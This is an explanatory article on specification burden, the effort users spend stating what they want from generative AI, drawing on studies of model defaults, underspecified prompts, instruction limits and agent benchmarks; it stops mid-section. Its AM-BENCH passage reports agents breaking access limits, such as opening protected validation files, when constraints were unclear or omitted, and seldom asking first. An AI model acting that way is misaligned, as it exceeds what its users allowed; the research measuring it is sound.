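# How much users must spell out to get what they want from generative AI

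## What is specification burden, and what does it mean for an output to match a user's intent?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code and other material from a prompt, which is everything a user gives the model to tell it what to produce, including typed instructions, files and examples. A user who wants a particular result must put enough detail in the prompt for the model to produce that result rather than another plausible one. Specification burden is the total effort a user spends on stating, revising and completing a request until the output is acceptable. It arises in ordinary use, where the user wants help and the model tries to give it.

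*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) compares two prompts for a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from large amounts of text to generate more of it. The first is "Write a toast for Taylor." The model returns a toast, but the prompt includes nothing about who Taylor is or what the guests will be celebrating. In the second, the user requests a heartwarming toast for a best friend's retirement party, about five minutes long, with a humorous twist and good wishes for the golf course. The user may have wanted the same speech both times, but only the second prompt describes it in much detail.

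A human speechwriter might not need the longer version. Subramonyam and colleagues observe that someone looking for help could choose a person who knows Taylor well and has been to many such parties, then just ask for a retirement toast. How much a user must spell out therefore depends on both the task and what the recipient already knows.

### From giving commands to describing a result

Usability researcher Jakob Nielsen's *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (2023) divides the history of computing into three styles of use. From about 1945, users handed in a complete workflow, often on punched cards, and collected the result hours later. From about 1964, they gave one command at a time and saw its effect before giving the next. Most software still works this way, including software with menus and icons. With generative AI, users state the outcome they want but not the steps for producing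 it. Nielsen's example is a magazine cover showing a cowboy in a space suit on an airless planet with two red moons. An illustrator using Photoshop in 2021 would have needed hundreds of commands to make it, whereas an image generator produced four candidates from one sentence in a few seconds.

Describing a result without listing the operations that produce it is a practice older than LLMs. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, point out that SQL, a language for querying databases, and HTML, the language of web pages, also work this way. But both have a strict grammar, and a database rejects a query that lacks a required part. An LLM accepts a request at any level of detail, so a user gets no error message for saying too little.

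Nielsen notes that users who work by command, one step at a time, do not need a fully formed goal, because they can look at each intermediate result and adjust. Someone who writes Taylor's toast in a word processor settles its length, its tone and the golf joke while writing, without having to describe them. If the same person asks a model for the toast, they must either state each of these decisions or leave the model to guess it. In Nielsen's own case, the space suits came out wrong, and fixing them would have taken another round.

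Users therefore spend less effort operating a program and more describing the result they want. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) argues that automation moves effort in software development from implementation to specification and validation. The shift matters most with agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, often without a person watching. Trial and error is rarely practical when a result takes hours or days to arrive. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) reports that people who write instructions for such long tasks try to anticipate ambiguities, errors and edge cases before the work begins. Nielsen, in *Intent by Discovery*, describes these long runs as a return to batch processing, in which users wait a long time between making a request and first seeing a result.

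### Intent, specification and defaults

User intent is the result the user wants, including unstated requirements and some the user has not yet thought of. Psychologists often use "intent" more narrowly. Subramonyam and colleagues, for instance, distinguish a goal (an abstract desire, such as having a good toast for the party) from an intention (the mental state that turns that desire into a plan of action). Their "gulf of envisioning" is the gap between having an aim and being able to write a prompt that will achieve it.

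A specification is the part of a user's intent that has reached a form the model can read, and it nearly always covers less than the whole intent. In *Design Changing from Artifact-Production to Intent-Shaping*, Nielsen calls a prompt the user's first rough attempt to express an intent that also includes unstated trade-offs, tolerance for risk, the setting in which the result will be used and the failures the user would find unacceptable. In *Intent by Discovery*, Nielsen adds that a usable statement of intent needs an outcome, constraints and a "delegation boundary", a limit on what the system may do on its own. A request to plan a trip to Chicago leaves out the budget, the meetings that cannot move, and whether the system may buy tickets or only prepare options. For Taylor's toast, the boundary hardly matters while the model only drafts, but it would matter if an agent had access to the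 user's email and could search old messages for anecdotes or send the draft to the host.

Every request omits something, and most omissions are harmless. A user who asks for a toast, for example, does not specify the typeface and does not care about it. Underspecification is the omission of requirements that matter, so that several valid but different outputs fit the request. This definition follows *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which studied developers' prompts for products such as a travel adviser. A developer may specify the adviser's tone and tasks in detail and still not settle whether it should remind travellers about visas. Yang and colleagues consider the problem less serious for end users, whose prompts are typically one-off and succeed as soon as one response satisfies the user. Their point about reliability is fair, but it does not address how many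 attempts the user makes before getting that response, and those attempts are a large part of specification burden.

When a user leaves a detail unspecified, the model still has to produce something, and what it produces is the default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the company's public rules for how its models should behave, describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" where nobody has stated a preference. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) cautions that such defaults are often reasonable but are the model's choices, not the user's. A default that matches what the user wants saves the effort of stating it. If a user wants a five-minute toast and the model's usual toast runs that long, the user need not mention length. If the model's usual toast runs one minute, the user must either ask for more at the start or notice the shortfall and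 correct it. The specification burden for the same intent can therefore differ between models.

### Why nobody has a single measure of the burden

"Specification burden" is a descriptive label, with no agreed measure, for the work people do because of the gap between what they ask for and what they want, or the difficulty of describing it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the gap between informal requirements and the precise behaviour of a program the "intent gap", while Terry and colleagues use "specification problem" for the difficulty of giving a complete and correct description. Researchers estimate the burden through proxies, chiefly prompt length, number of turns, time and rated workload.

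Prompt length is the easiest measure of specification burden to collect and probably the least reliable. In *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), a study of a system that helps people formulate prompts, one participant wrote 1,353 words over twelve turns and another wrote 138 words in a single turn, yet both prompts scored below 50% on structural completeness. A user may also paste a long document in two seconds, or think for ten minutes before writing a short prompt.

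*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) counts the prompts in 718 interactions between programmers and an LLM, measures their total and average length, and records how many served to clarify, to debug, or to generate code or tests. More explicit specifications were linked to fewer failures, and adjusting for these measures did not materially change that link, so participants did not do better merely because they wrote more or longer prompts. The effort visible in a chat log is therefore a poor guide to how much of the user's intent has reached the model.

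The number of turns captures revision, which length alone does not. *Promptile* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reusing a person's past prompting strategies lets a model satisfy requirements earlier in a conversation, with less repeated prompting. But turn counts can mislead, because a user who gives up after one bad answer produces a very short conversation, while a user who enjoys exploring produces a long one. Time has a similar weakness, since it mixes thinking, typing, reading and waiting. Nielsen proposes the time needed to correct a result as a better measure than total time on a task, because an agent may work for hours while its user does something else.

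Researchers often measure felt effort with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate things like mental demand, effort and frustration. *Asking Questions the Right Way* compares changes in these ratings with changes in participants' brain activity. The ratings come closest to what "burden" means in everyday speech, but they usually cover a whole task and cannot easily separate the strain of describing a toast from the strain of judging one.

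All of these proxies also depend on when the user stops. Someone who will accept any decent toast has a lighter burden than someone who wants one that moves the guests to tears, even if both start with the same five-word prompt. A comparison of effort means little without a record of how good the accepted output was.

### Two meanings of "intent alignment"

The phrase "intent alignment" has one meaning in AI safety research and another in human-computer interaction. The safety researcher Paul Christiano explained the older sense in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that an AI system is intent aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". The worry behind this definition is that a system might work against what people want. The definition leaves aside how much the system knows about its user, so an assistant that tries to do what its user wants but misunderstands an instruction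 is still aligned in this sense.

Researchers in human-computer interaction apply the phrase "intent alignment" to outputs. *Beyond Prompts* (2024) describes it as ensuring that AI "produces outcomes as intended by users". In this sense, intent alignment is the degree to which an output matches what the user meant.

A model can satisfy Christiano's definition and still produce an output that doesn't match the user's intent. Suppose a model does its best with "Write a toast for Taylor" and produces a charming wedding speech, but the user is going to a retirement party. The model meets the definition because it was trying to do what the user wanted, even though the speech is for the wrong occasion. Conversely, a stock retirement speech from a website may suit the user perfectly even though no system was trying to do what the user wanted.

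*Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (2026) reports that 12.8% of the students surveyed gave a substantive answer to an optional question about difficulties, and that 40% of those answers concerned the fit between prompt and intent. One student had described things in great detail but found that the system "still does not understand what I mean". The group that answered is too small and self-selected to show how common the problem is.

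"Understand" can have a precise meaning here. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) proposes a formal test. Write π(· | p) for the probabilities of a model's possible responses to a prompt p. The model comprehends intent if, for any two prompts p₁ and p₂,

π(· | p₁) = π(· | p₂) when both express the same intent, and π(· | p₁) ≠ π(· | p₂) when they express different intents.

A model should thus treat "Write a toast for Taylor" and "Compose a toast to Taylor" alike, and should respond differently once the word "retirement" appears. This is a sensible test of how a model reads prompts, but passing it does not guarantee that the output matches the user's intent. Two people may type the same five words, one for a retirement and one for a wedding. If the model receives nothing else, it has the same set of probabilities for both, and better comprehension can't distinguish the two intents.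 The missing information has to come from a longer prompt, a stored memory, a file, or a clarifying question that the model asks before or during the work.

*Beyond Prompts* reports a small study in which eight participants worked in pairs. The user in each pair did the same task once with GPT-4 and once with a human assistant who could consult GPT-4. The human assistants asked about the user's situation, sought feedback and passed on only the suggestions that seemed to fit. GPT-4 by itself tended to answer with long general lists, which users felt did not fully reflect their intentions. The comparison is suggestive at best, because there were only four pairs, the model is old, and users could speak aloud to the human assistant. It fits the point about information, since the assistants had access to the same model and added what they had learned by asking.

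### Agreeing on the result, agreeing on the method, and checking

Terry and colleagues divide the match between user and system into three objectives, one for each stage of an exchange. Specification alignment means agreeing on what the system should produce, process alignment means agreeing on how it should produce it, and evaluation alignment means helping the user verify and understand the output. Their running example is a user asking a coding assistant for a to-do list app.

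| Objective | The TODO app of Terry and colleagues | Taylor's toast |
|---|---|---|
| Specification alignment | The assistant announces an app in JavaScript and HTML in which users can add and delete items | The model announces a humorous five-minute speech for a retirement party |
| Process alignment | The assistant names the libraries and coding style it will use | The user tells the model to work only from a supplied list of anecdotes |
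| Evaluation alignment | The user runs the code in an isolated test environment and reads the comments in it | The model estimates the speaking time and marks any claim about Taylor that did not come from the user |

Specification alignment concerns how a model interprets a request, not how skillfully it carries it out. Terry and colleagues note that one image generator may produce photorealistic images that omit details the user asked for, while another may include every detail but draw them badly. The distinction matters for studying specification burden because more description can help when a model has misinterpreted the request. It helps much less when the model has interpreted the request correctly but cannot write a funny line.

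The user and the system do not have to agree on the result before the work starts. The system can state its interpretation of the request before, during or after the work. Terry and colleagues observe that acting first is sometimes more efficient, because editing a nearly correct result may take no longer than editing the description. A draft toast, for example, is very easy to discard. When actions are expensive, unsafe or impossible to undo, Terry and colleagues recommend letting the user confirm the system's interpretation first.

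Users also need to know that the system has understood their intent. *Prompting Considered Harmful*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, treats this as part of the aim of any AI interface, along with letting users express that intent. Without that assurance, users have to check the output. Nielsen expects this checking to become the bottleneck as execution becomes easier. Checking is also hard to separate from specifying, since people can revise a request only after they have seen what is wrong.

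### Four layers of a request

An output can match a request at one level and miss it at another. Four levels are useful to distinguish: the literal words, the evident purpose, the unstated requirements and the wishes the user has not yet formed. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, draws similar distinctions among the first three.

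An output can fit the literal words of a request without matching the user's intent. "To Taylor!" is a toast for Taylor, but almost nobody who asked for one would accept it. Anthropic wants its models to read a user's immediate desires "neither too literally nor too liberally." Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, and someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want new content.

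The evident purpose is what a sensible reader would infer about how the result will be used. Someone will read the toast aloud to people who like Taylor, so it should sound natural in speech and flatter its subject. Anthropic's corresponding category is "final goals", and its example is a programmer who asks a model to fix one bug but presumably wants the whole program to work. The model should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them.

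Unstated requirements are conditions that the result must meet but the prompt does not mention. When the user types only the short request, these include the retirement, the five minutes and the golf. The fuller request states those three but may still omit others, such as leaving out Taylor's divorce or inventing no stories. Anthropic calls such requirements "background desiderata" and describes them as standards that users might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals. For example, a programmer rarely thinks to say that the code should stay in the same programming language. Asking users to be thorough will not reliably reveal these requirements, because people tend to notice them only when an output violates them.

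Some wishes are missing from a prompt because the user has not yet formed them, not because the user left them out. Subramonyam and colleagues describe an "intentionality gap" in people who go straight from a goal to judging the model's text. Because they haven't planned the piece, they may lack a clear sense of what it should be about, and so have little to judge it against. The person who asked for Taylor's toast may read a draft full of golf jokes and realise only then that the speech should be about the years the two friends worked together. The draft met every requirement in the fuller prompt, so it matched the user's intent before they read it, but not after.

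## What does a model do with what a request leaves out?

A model fills in what a request leaves out by generating text that its training made likely after such a prompt. The output usually includes no note that other results would have fitted the request just as well.

When a model fills in what a request leaves out, its choices are hard to notice. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that an attentive reader can find the competing readings of an ambiguous request in its wording, but nothing in the wording shows that a detail is missing. Users rarely know what information the model lacks, and the model can answer confidently after filling in details they never gave.

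### How training settles the choice

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then adjust it with example answers and feedback in a phase called post-training. This second phase makes the answers that raters prefer more likely and other answers less likely. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result when developers maximise a reward while penalising the model for drifting from its starting point:

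π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, r(x, y) is the reward for that response, and β grows as the penalty weakens. The sign ∝ means "proportional to".

The exponential can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability. Suppose a toast about golf and a toast about friendship start out equally likely, but the golf toast earns a reward of 1.0 and the friendship toast earns 0.9. With β at 10, the model writes the golf toast about 73% of the time, and with β at 50, more than 99% of the time. A slight majority among raters can therefore become a nearly fixed default for everyone who doesn't specify a theme.

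A strong default does little harm if users can easily override it. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products but switches once it learns that the user is vegan. To see whether defaults stay this easy to override, they trained copies of three models towards one side of everyday value conflicts, such as individual choice against the interests of the group. Early in training, the models took the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt favoured neither. As training continued, they became worse at taking the opposite side when the prompt told them to. The training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment does not measure any released model, but it suggests that the same training can make a default both stronger and harder to override.

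*Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) found that defaults were much easier to override in four openly available models. Hou and Tang gave the models logic puzzles with several correct solutions and told them that any of these would do. On puzzles with six solutions, each model's most frequent solution made up 58% to 72% of its valid answers, compared with about 26% if it had chosen evenly. Different models often had the same most frequent solution. But when Hou and Tang added facts that left only one solution, the models found it in 95% to 100% of attempts on average, even when they had rarely given that solution before. A user who wants an uncommon result may therefore need to add only a little detail, provided they know which detail to add.

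Details of a prompt that the user didn't intend as instructions can also change the model's choice. When the puzzles used arbitrary words as labels, reversing the order in which the prompt listed the possible values shifted about 40 percentage points of the answers towards the solution that the new order favoured. Similarly, if a user lists three possible themes for a toast in no particular order, their order could still affect which one the model picks.

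Narrow defaults are common but not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, produce more varied output than the material they should resemble. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked 13 Olmo 3 models through training and found that the stage at which their output lost variety depended on the training data. Users therefore can't assume that two models will handle the same omission the same way, even if their developers followed the same training recipe.

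### Which omissions a model fills correctly

The most detailed evidence on how well defaults match unstated wishes comes from Yang and colleagues. They had models give travel advice, write product descriptions and explain code. For each task they collected 20 plausible requirements from existing prompts, from brainstorming with a model and from an analysis of model errors, and kept those that people judged important. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20, in rotation, so that every requirement was missing from half the prompts. Scripts and an LLM judge checked the outputs. The judge agreed with a human annotator 95.6% of the time.

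The main comparison used GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by as much as 93.1. Yet in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so stating it would have made almost no difference.

The kind of requirement made a large difference. Models reached the 98% mark for 70.7% of unstated format requirements, such as opening with a summary or avoiding special characters. They reached it for only 22.9% of conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations, such as a weather warning that matters only for certain trips and dates. Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models habits that suit nearly every request, while special cases are harder to predict.

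The models probably do worse than the 22.9% figure suggests, because the judge counted a requirement as met whenever it did not apply. A travel adviser that never mentions visas would pass on every domestic trip. A missing requirement that applies only to some requests is also hard to discover in practice. Yang and colleagues calculate that if a requirement applies to 20% of requests and the model violates it in half of those, someone must inspect about 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one violation, assuming they would recognise it.

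Developers did not seem to know which requirements they could safely omit. Models met 65.2% of the requirements found in existing prompts without being told, which suggests that people often specify what they would have received anyway. The equivalent figure for requirements found by analysing errors was 21.5%, which is low partly because those requirements came from mistakes that models had made.

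Models also meet unstated requirements less consistently from one version to the next than stated ones. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. When a prompt left a requirement unstated, changing versions lowered the rate at which the model met it by more than 20 percentage points in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as when the requirement was stated. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim. Users who had relied on getting such text by default would have had to start asking for it.

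The exact percentages are specific to these requirements and models. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the share of unstated requirements that models almost always met was only 25.1%, although the other patterns held. Stronger models also did somewhat better, with o3-mini reaching 44.7% on the original tasks. Today's models may well do better still.

Even a more skilled model cannot supply every kind of missing detail. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) compared complete prompts in mathematics, medicine and coding with versions that lacked necessary information. The complete prompts scored between 10.9 and 95.3 points higher. A model can often guess that a reader would like a summary, because most readers do, but it has no similar basis for guessing a number that the user left out of a sum.

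### Stating every requirement at once

Yang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 followed requirements less reliably when a prompt contained many of them, which could be a problem for users who write everything down because they can't tell which defaults to trust. The models met 98.7% of requirements on average when each requirement appeared alone. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama.

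Some requirements conflict. Asking for an explanation that a beginner can follow made models less likely to describe error handling or list the libraries the code needs. But the models also dropped requirements that had no obvious conflict with the others. For instance, GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points when the prompt contained the longer list.

Even when the average is 85%, a user who needs every requirement met may rarely get an output that meets them all. If each of 19 requirements had an independent 85% chance of being met, all 19 would be met in fewer than 5% of outputs. Real requirements are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why tests that demand full compliance show such steep declines.

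*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints at a time, checking each constraint with fixed rules. The strongest model's success rate fell below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models fell below that level at three or fewer. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) tested five models with 10 to 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost every answer from each model broke at least one, however the prompt presented them. These tests use more checkable rules than most people would write for a toast, but a company's standing instructions to a chatbot can easily include as many.

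Whether a model follows a requirement can depend on where it appears in the prompt and how many others there are. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), most models followed constraints near the start of a list more reliably than those near the end, while Claude and Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Nearly all the models complied less once a prompt had more than 15 constraints.

Leaving out requirements that the model meets by default can improve the result. Yang and colleagues built a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state. It raised Llama's average accuracy by 3.8% while cutting prompt length by more than 40%. The program relied on example requests and an automatic check for every requirement. Someone writing a single prompt has neither, and must judge from experience what the model will do unasked.

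### Why consistent answers do not show that a request was clear

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tests whether sending the same prompt several times reveals if it left something out. This method assumes that the answers will differ if the prompt left something open, and that matching answers mean there was only one reasonable way to read it. The paper tests this on programming tasks, where running the code shows whether two answers behave alike.

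Richter and Papadakis used 378 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, in versions that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs for every problem. Two programs counted as the same reading of a problem if they gave identical results on all the benchmark's test inputs.

Defective descriptions increased variation among the programs on average, so disagreement is a useful warning. But across the models and the three kinds of rewriting, all ten programs written from a defective description agreed in 50.3% to 73.0% of tasks, which left no warning of the defect.

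In 23% to 55% of the rewritten tasks, the model consistently settled on a single reading that failed the benchmark's tests, compared with 10% to 11% for the original descriptions. Failing the tests means that the program differed from what the benchmark's creators intended. It may still have been a sensible response to an ambiguous description, and no program could have satisfied every part of a contradictory one. The result therefore shows less about the models' programming skill than about how little can be inferred from their consistency.

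One of the original problems asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. This could mean the largest number of either kind or only the largest whole number. The tests showed that the author wanted the largest whole number, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 defaulted to the largest number of either kind each time.

Sampling a model's responses to the same request many times shows how strongly it defaults to one reading, but not how clear the request is. The more intentions a request could express, the less clear it is, even if the model almost always responds to the same one. If ten attempts at "Write a toast for Taylor" all produced wedding speeches, that would show that the model usually assumes toasts are for weddings, not that Taylor is getting married.

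Taking more samples helps only a little. By the formula that Richter and Papadakis use, if ten samples match, the user can be 95% confident only that the next one has less than about a 26% chance of showing a different reading. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 samples per task and cost more than $391 for the whole set with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, the user would know only that the model rarely produces another reading, and the reading they wanted might be one it never produces.

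This weakness affects systems that ask a clarifying question only when their samples disagree. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a system with GPT-4.1-mini, using another model to play the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the questions raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%, well short of the 75.8% reached with the original descriptions. Depending on the benchmark, the system wrote a wrong program without asking any question on 11.0% to 49.7% of tasks. It could also ask about the wrong detail, such as empty lists when two mistaken programs differed only in how they handled them.

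In the same study, underspecification did much less damage on two other benchmarks, whose task descriptions include sample inputs and outputs. The examples seem to have conveyed part of the intent that the text no longer expressed.

### When a research agent answers a different question

When a model misreads a request, the mistake does more harm if the model acts on it for a long time. Deep research agents plan searches, read what they find and write a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a test framework called UNDERSPEC-DR to study what happens when such an agent receives an incomplete question.

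One study began by collecting omissions from real use. Three junior researchers used an agent called DR Tulu for two weeks, revising and resubmitting a question when the answer did not meet their expectations. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final question included information missing from the first. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked limits on scope, such as a period, place or population, 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer. Some lacked more than one of these.

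The figure of 176 out of 203 comes from only three people and covers questions that had already failed at least once, so it can't show how often a first question is good enough. But when these researchers repaired a question, they nearly always added something, and it was usually something they could in principle have included at the start.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. They gave the complete and incomplete versions to DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools, and scored every report against the needs expressed in the complete question. Removing all three kinds of information reduced coverage of those needs by between 26% and 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. Removing only the scope or only the technical terms also reduced coverage in most comparisons, while removing only the preferences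 usually had a smaller effect.

Despite this loss, the agents' citations were not detectably less reliable when questions left information out. For DR Tulu, 50.5% of cited documents supported the claims attached to them when questions were complete, compared with 50.9% when questions were most incomplete. For GPT-5.4, the shares were 70.9% and 68.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A reader could therefore check every source, find the report as well supported as usual, and not notice that it wasn't what the user wanted.

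One question asked about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When Wen and colleagues removed the operation from the question, DR Tulu wrote mainly about another real use of the drug, treating patients who cough up blood from the lungs. Its coverage score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Some omissions did no harm. Another question asked how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. With the severity left out, the agent still covered severe cases, and its score stayed at 1.0. A third answer improved when vaguer terms replaced "sodium hydroxide" and "zeolite" in the question, because the agent discussed those materials anyway, along with others. These cases fit the pattern Yang and colleagues found in shorter tasks, where an omission does no harm if the default happens to supply what the user wanted.

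The agents' search records suggest that the substitutes came from what the agents had learned in training. Wen and colleagues checked whether each word in the searches came from the user's question, an earlier search or a document the agent had already retrieved. With incomplete questions, more words came from none of these. This is partly because a shorter question contains fewer words to trace. But the agents also made no greater use of terms from retrieved documents in later searches, even though they retrieved more new documents and moved between aspects of the topic more often.

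Wen and colleagues also sorted the agents' responses into three categories: Ask (the agent asked the user for clarification), Assume (it stated an assumption and proceeded) and Unaware (it proceeded with no visible sign that anything was missing). With the most incomplete questions, Unaware was the largest category in eight of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark. Ask never exceeded 18.1% of responses.

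Stating an assumption lets the user correct it. But in three of the four types of incomplete question, reports that stated an assumption lost more coverage than those that did not. The assumptions may not have caused the loss, since agents may have been more likely to state one when the question was especially vague and therefore harder to answer.

### When an agent lacks a goal, context or a limit

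Research agents mostly read and write, but other agents change files, adjust permissions and submit forms, so a user may care about what the agent does along the way as well as the result. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the two separately. It adapts 48 practical tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or preparing a sales report. Each task has a full request and six weaker versions, each with the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing.

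The goal is the result the user wants, and the context is the information needed to find the right inputs and produce that result. Constraints are limits on what the agent may do or open. Huang and colleagues ran five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in each of four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and tools). Each pairing of model and harness attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

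| Version of the request | Completed the task | Complied with the constraints | Did both | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
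| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

The effect of a gap depended on what was missing. Agents seldom finished when the request lacked a clear goal. In one task, the full request asked for the number of lines in a file, but the version without a goal only identified the file, so an agent could not work out that the user wanted a line count. The low completion rate also includes runs in which the agent asked what to do and got no reply.

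Unclear context increased token use more than any other gap. Agents used about 66,600 more tokens (short pieces of text that the model reads or writes) on average than with the full request. Huang and colleagues think that some of the extra work went into finding and comparing possible sources. Task completion still fell almost as far as it did with unclear goals.

When constraints were ambiguous or missing, completion fell by an average of only 2.1 points, while compliance fell by 73.0 points. This is the most awkward outcome for users, because the finished work looks right. In a task that required a report on website access logs, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced identical reports in twelve runs across two harnesses and two versions of the request, but it broke an access rule in five of those runs.

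The 73-point fall needs careful reading because Huang and colleagues scored every run against the constraints in the full request, including those they had removed from the version the agent received. In the scheduling task, the full request told the agent not to open protected profiles or validation packets. The altered version dropped that ban, made the restricted tools sound harmless, and told the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful." An agent that opened the validation packet therefore failed the compliance check even though it was following the instructions it had received.

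The agents nearly always kept to the limit when the request stated it, but nearly always went ahead when the request left it out and seemed to permit the action. The 4.7% compliance rate therefore shows that the agents did not supply the limit themselves, not that they disobeyed. It does not isolate the effect of silence, since a request that merely omitted the ban, without inviting the agent to look around, might have led to fewer violations. A user who has a limit in mind but does not write it down should not expect the agent to infer it from the nature of the material.

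The ambiguous version is a somewhat fairer test of judgement. In the scheduling task, it still prohibited clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions presented the restricted items as part of the final submission. Compliance across all tasks was 46.6%, so agents broke the unclear limit slightly more often than they kept it.

Agents could have avoided some of these failures by asking. They asked in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal, but in only 5.8% of runs with ambiguous constraints and 4.9% of runs with missing constraints. This is understandable, since an agent can't easily continue without a goal but can continue without knowing a constraint. The harness also mattered, with agents in NullClaw asking in 26.6% of the underspecified runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

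Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to these questions might have helped. For each run in which an agent asked, they replaced the score with the average score of the same model and harness on the full version of the task. On this estimate, the share of runs that both finished and complied would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing.

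These estimates assume that the user gives a complete answer and that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start. They also leave out anything the agent did before it asked. The user's answer would come too late if the agent had already opened the protected file.

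## Why is it hard to put an intention into words?

Users could prevent many of these failures by stating the missing detail, but first they have to know what they want, realise that the model needs the detail and find words for it. Even someone willing to write a long prompt can fail at any of these.

### The gulf of envisioning

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who writes about design, described using any device as a cycle of seven stages. A person sets a goal, forms an intention, works out which actions will achieve it, performs them, perceives what the device did, interprets it and compares it with the goal. Norman wrote that people usually have trouble in two places. One is the gulf of execution, the gap between what people want to do and the actions a device offers, as when a writer can't find the command for larger type. The other is the gulf of evaluation, the gap between what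 a device shows and how people interpret it, as when the writer can't tell whether the file has saved.

Subramonyam and colleagues argue that designers mostly took the second stage, forming an intention, for granted. Users don't have to think hard about what they mean when they click the Bold button, for example. Prompting narrows the gulf of execution because there are no commands to find, but the user now has to put an intention into words. Subramonyam and colleagues divide the resulting gulf of envisioning into three gaps.

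The capability gap arises when users don't know what the model can do, and therefore what to ask of it. The person who needs a toast for Taylor may not know whether the model can time a speech, imitate their way of talking or find the best story in ten years of messages. Subramonyam and colleagues also include the difficulty of describing how to do a task. Their example is a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, which almost anyone can make but few can explain without making one, because they rely on seeing the bread and the jar to remember the next step. Similarly, someone who has given a dozen toasts may know when to pause for a laugh but never think to mention it.

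The instruction gap occurs when users know what they want but not which words will produce it. A user who wants a warm toast could tell the model to act as a best friend, ask for something heartfelt, or supply details about golf and Las Vegas. The user may think these all describe the same toast, but each can produce a different one, much as reordering the options changed the results in Hou and Tang's puzzles. Stronger models may narrow the instruction gap, but they could widen the capability gap, because each release makes users' understanding of what a model can do out of date.

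The intentionality gap is the user's lack of a clear idea to judge the result against. It differs from Norman's gulf of evaluation, which a clearer display can close. A user may easily read a toast the LLM has written and still be unable to answer "Can the LLM do better?"

Closing these gaps takes planning, which is mental work, and skipping it is often reasonable. Subramonyam and colleagues accept that a bare goal is enough for a user who needs only an adequate toast. Planning is worthwhile for someone who wants a very good one, or who would otherwise spend longer reading and correcting drafts. Their account is theoretical, based on cognitive psychology and an analysis of existing interfaces. They offer a way to sort users' difficulties but don't estimate how common each one is.

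### How two people share the work of being understood

Someone who asks another person for help faces the same gaps but doesn't have to close them alone. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe conversation as joint work in which speakers add to their common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and know they share. They call this process grounding.

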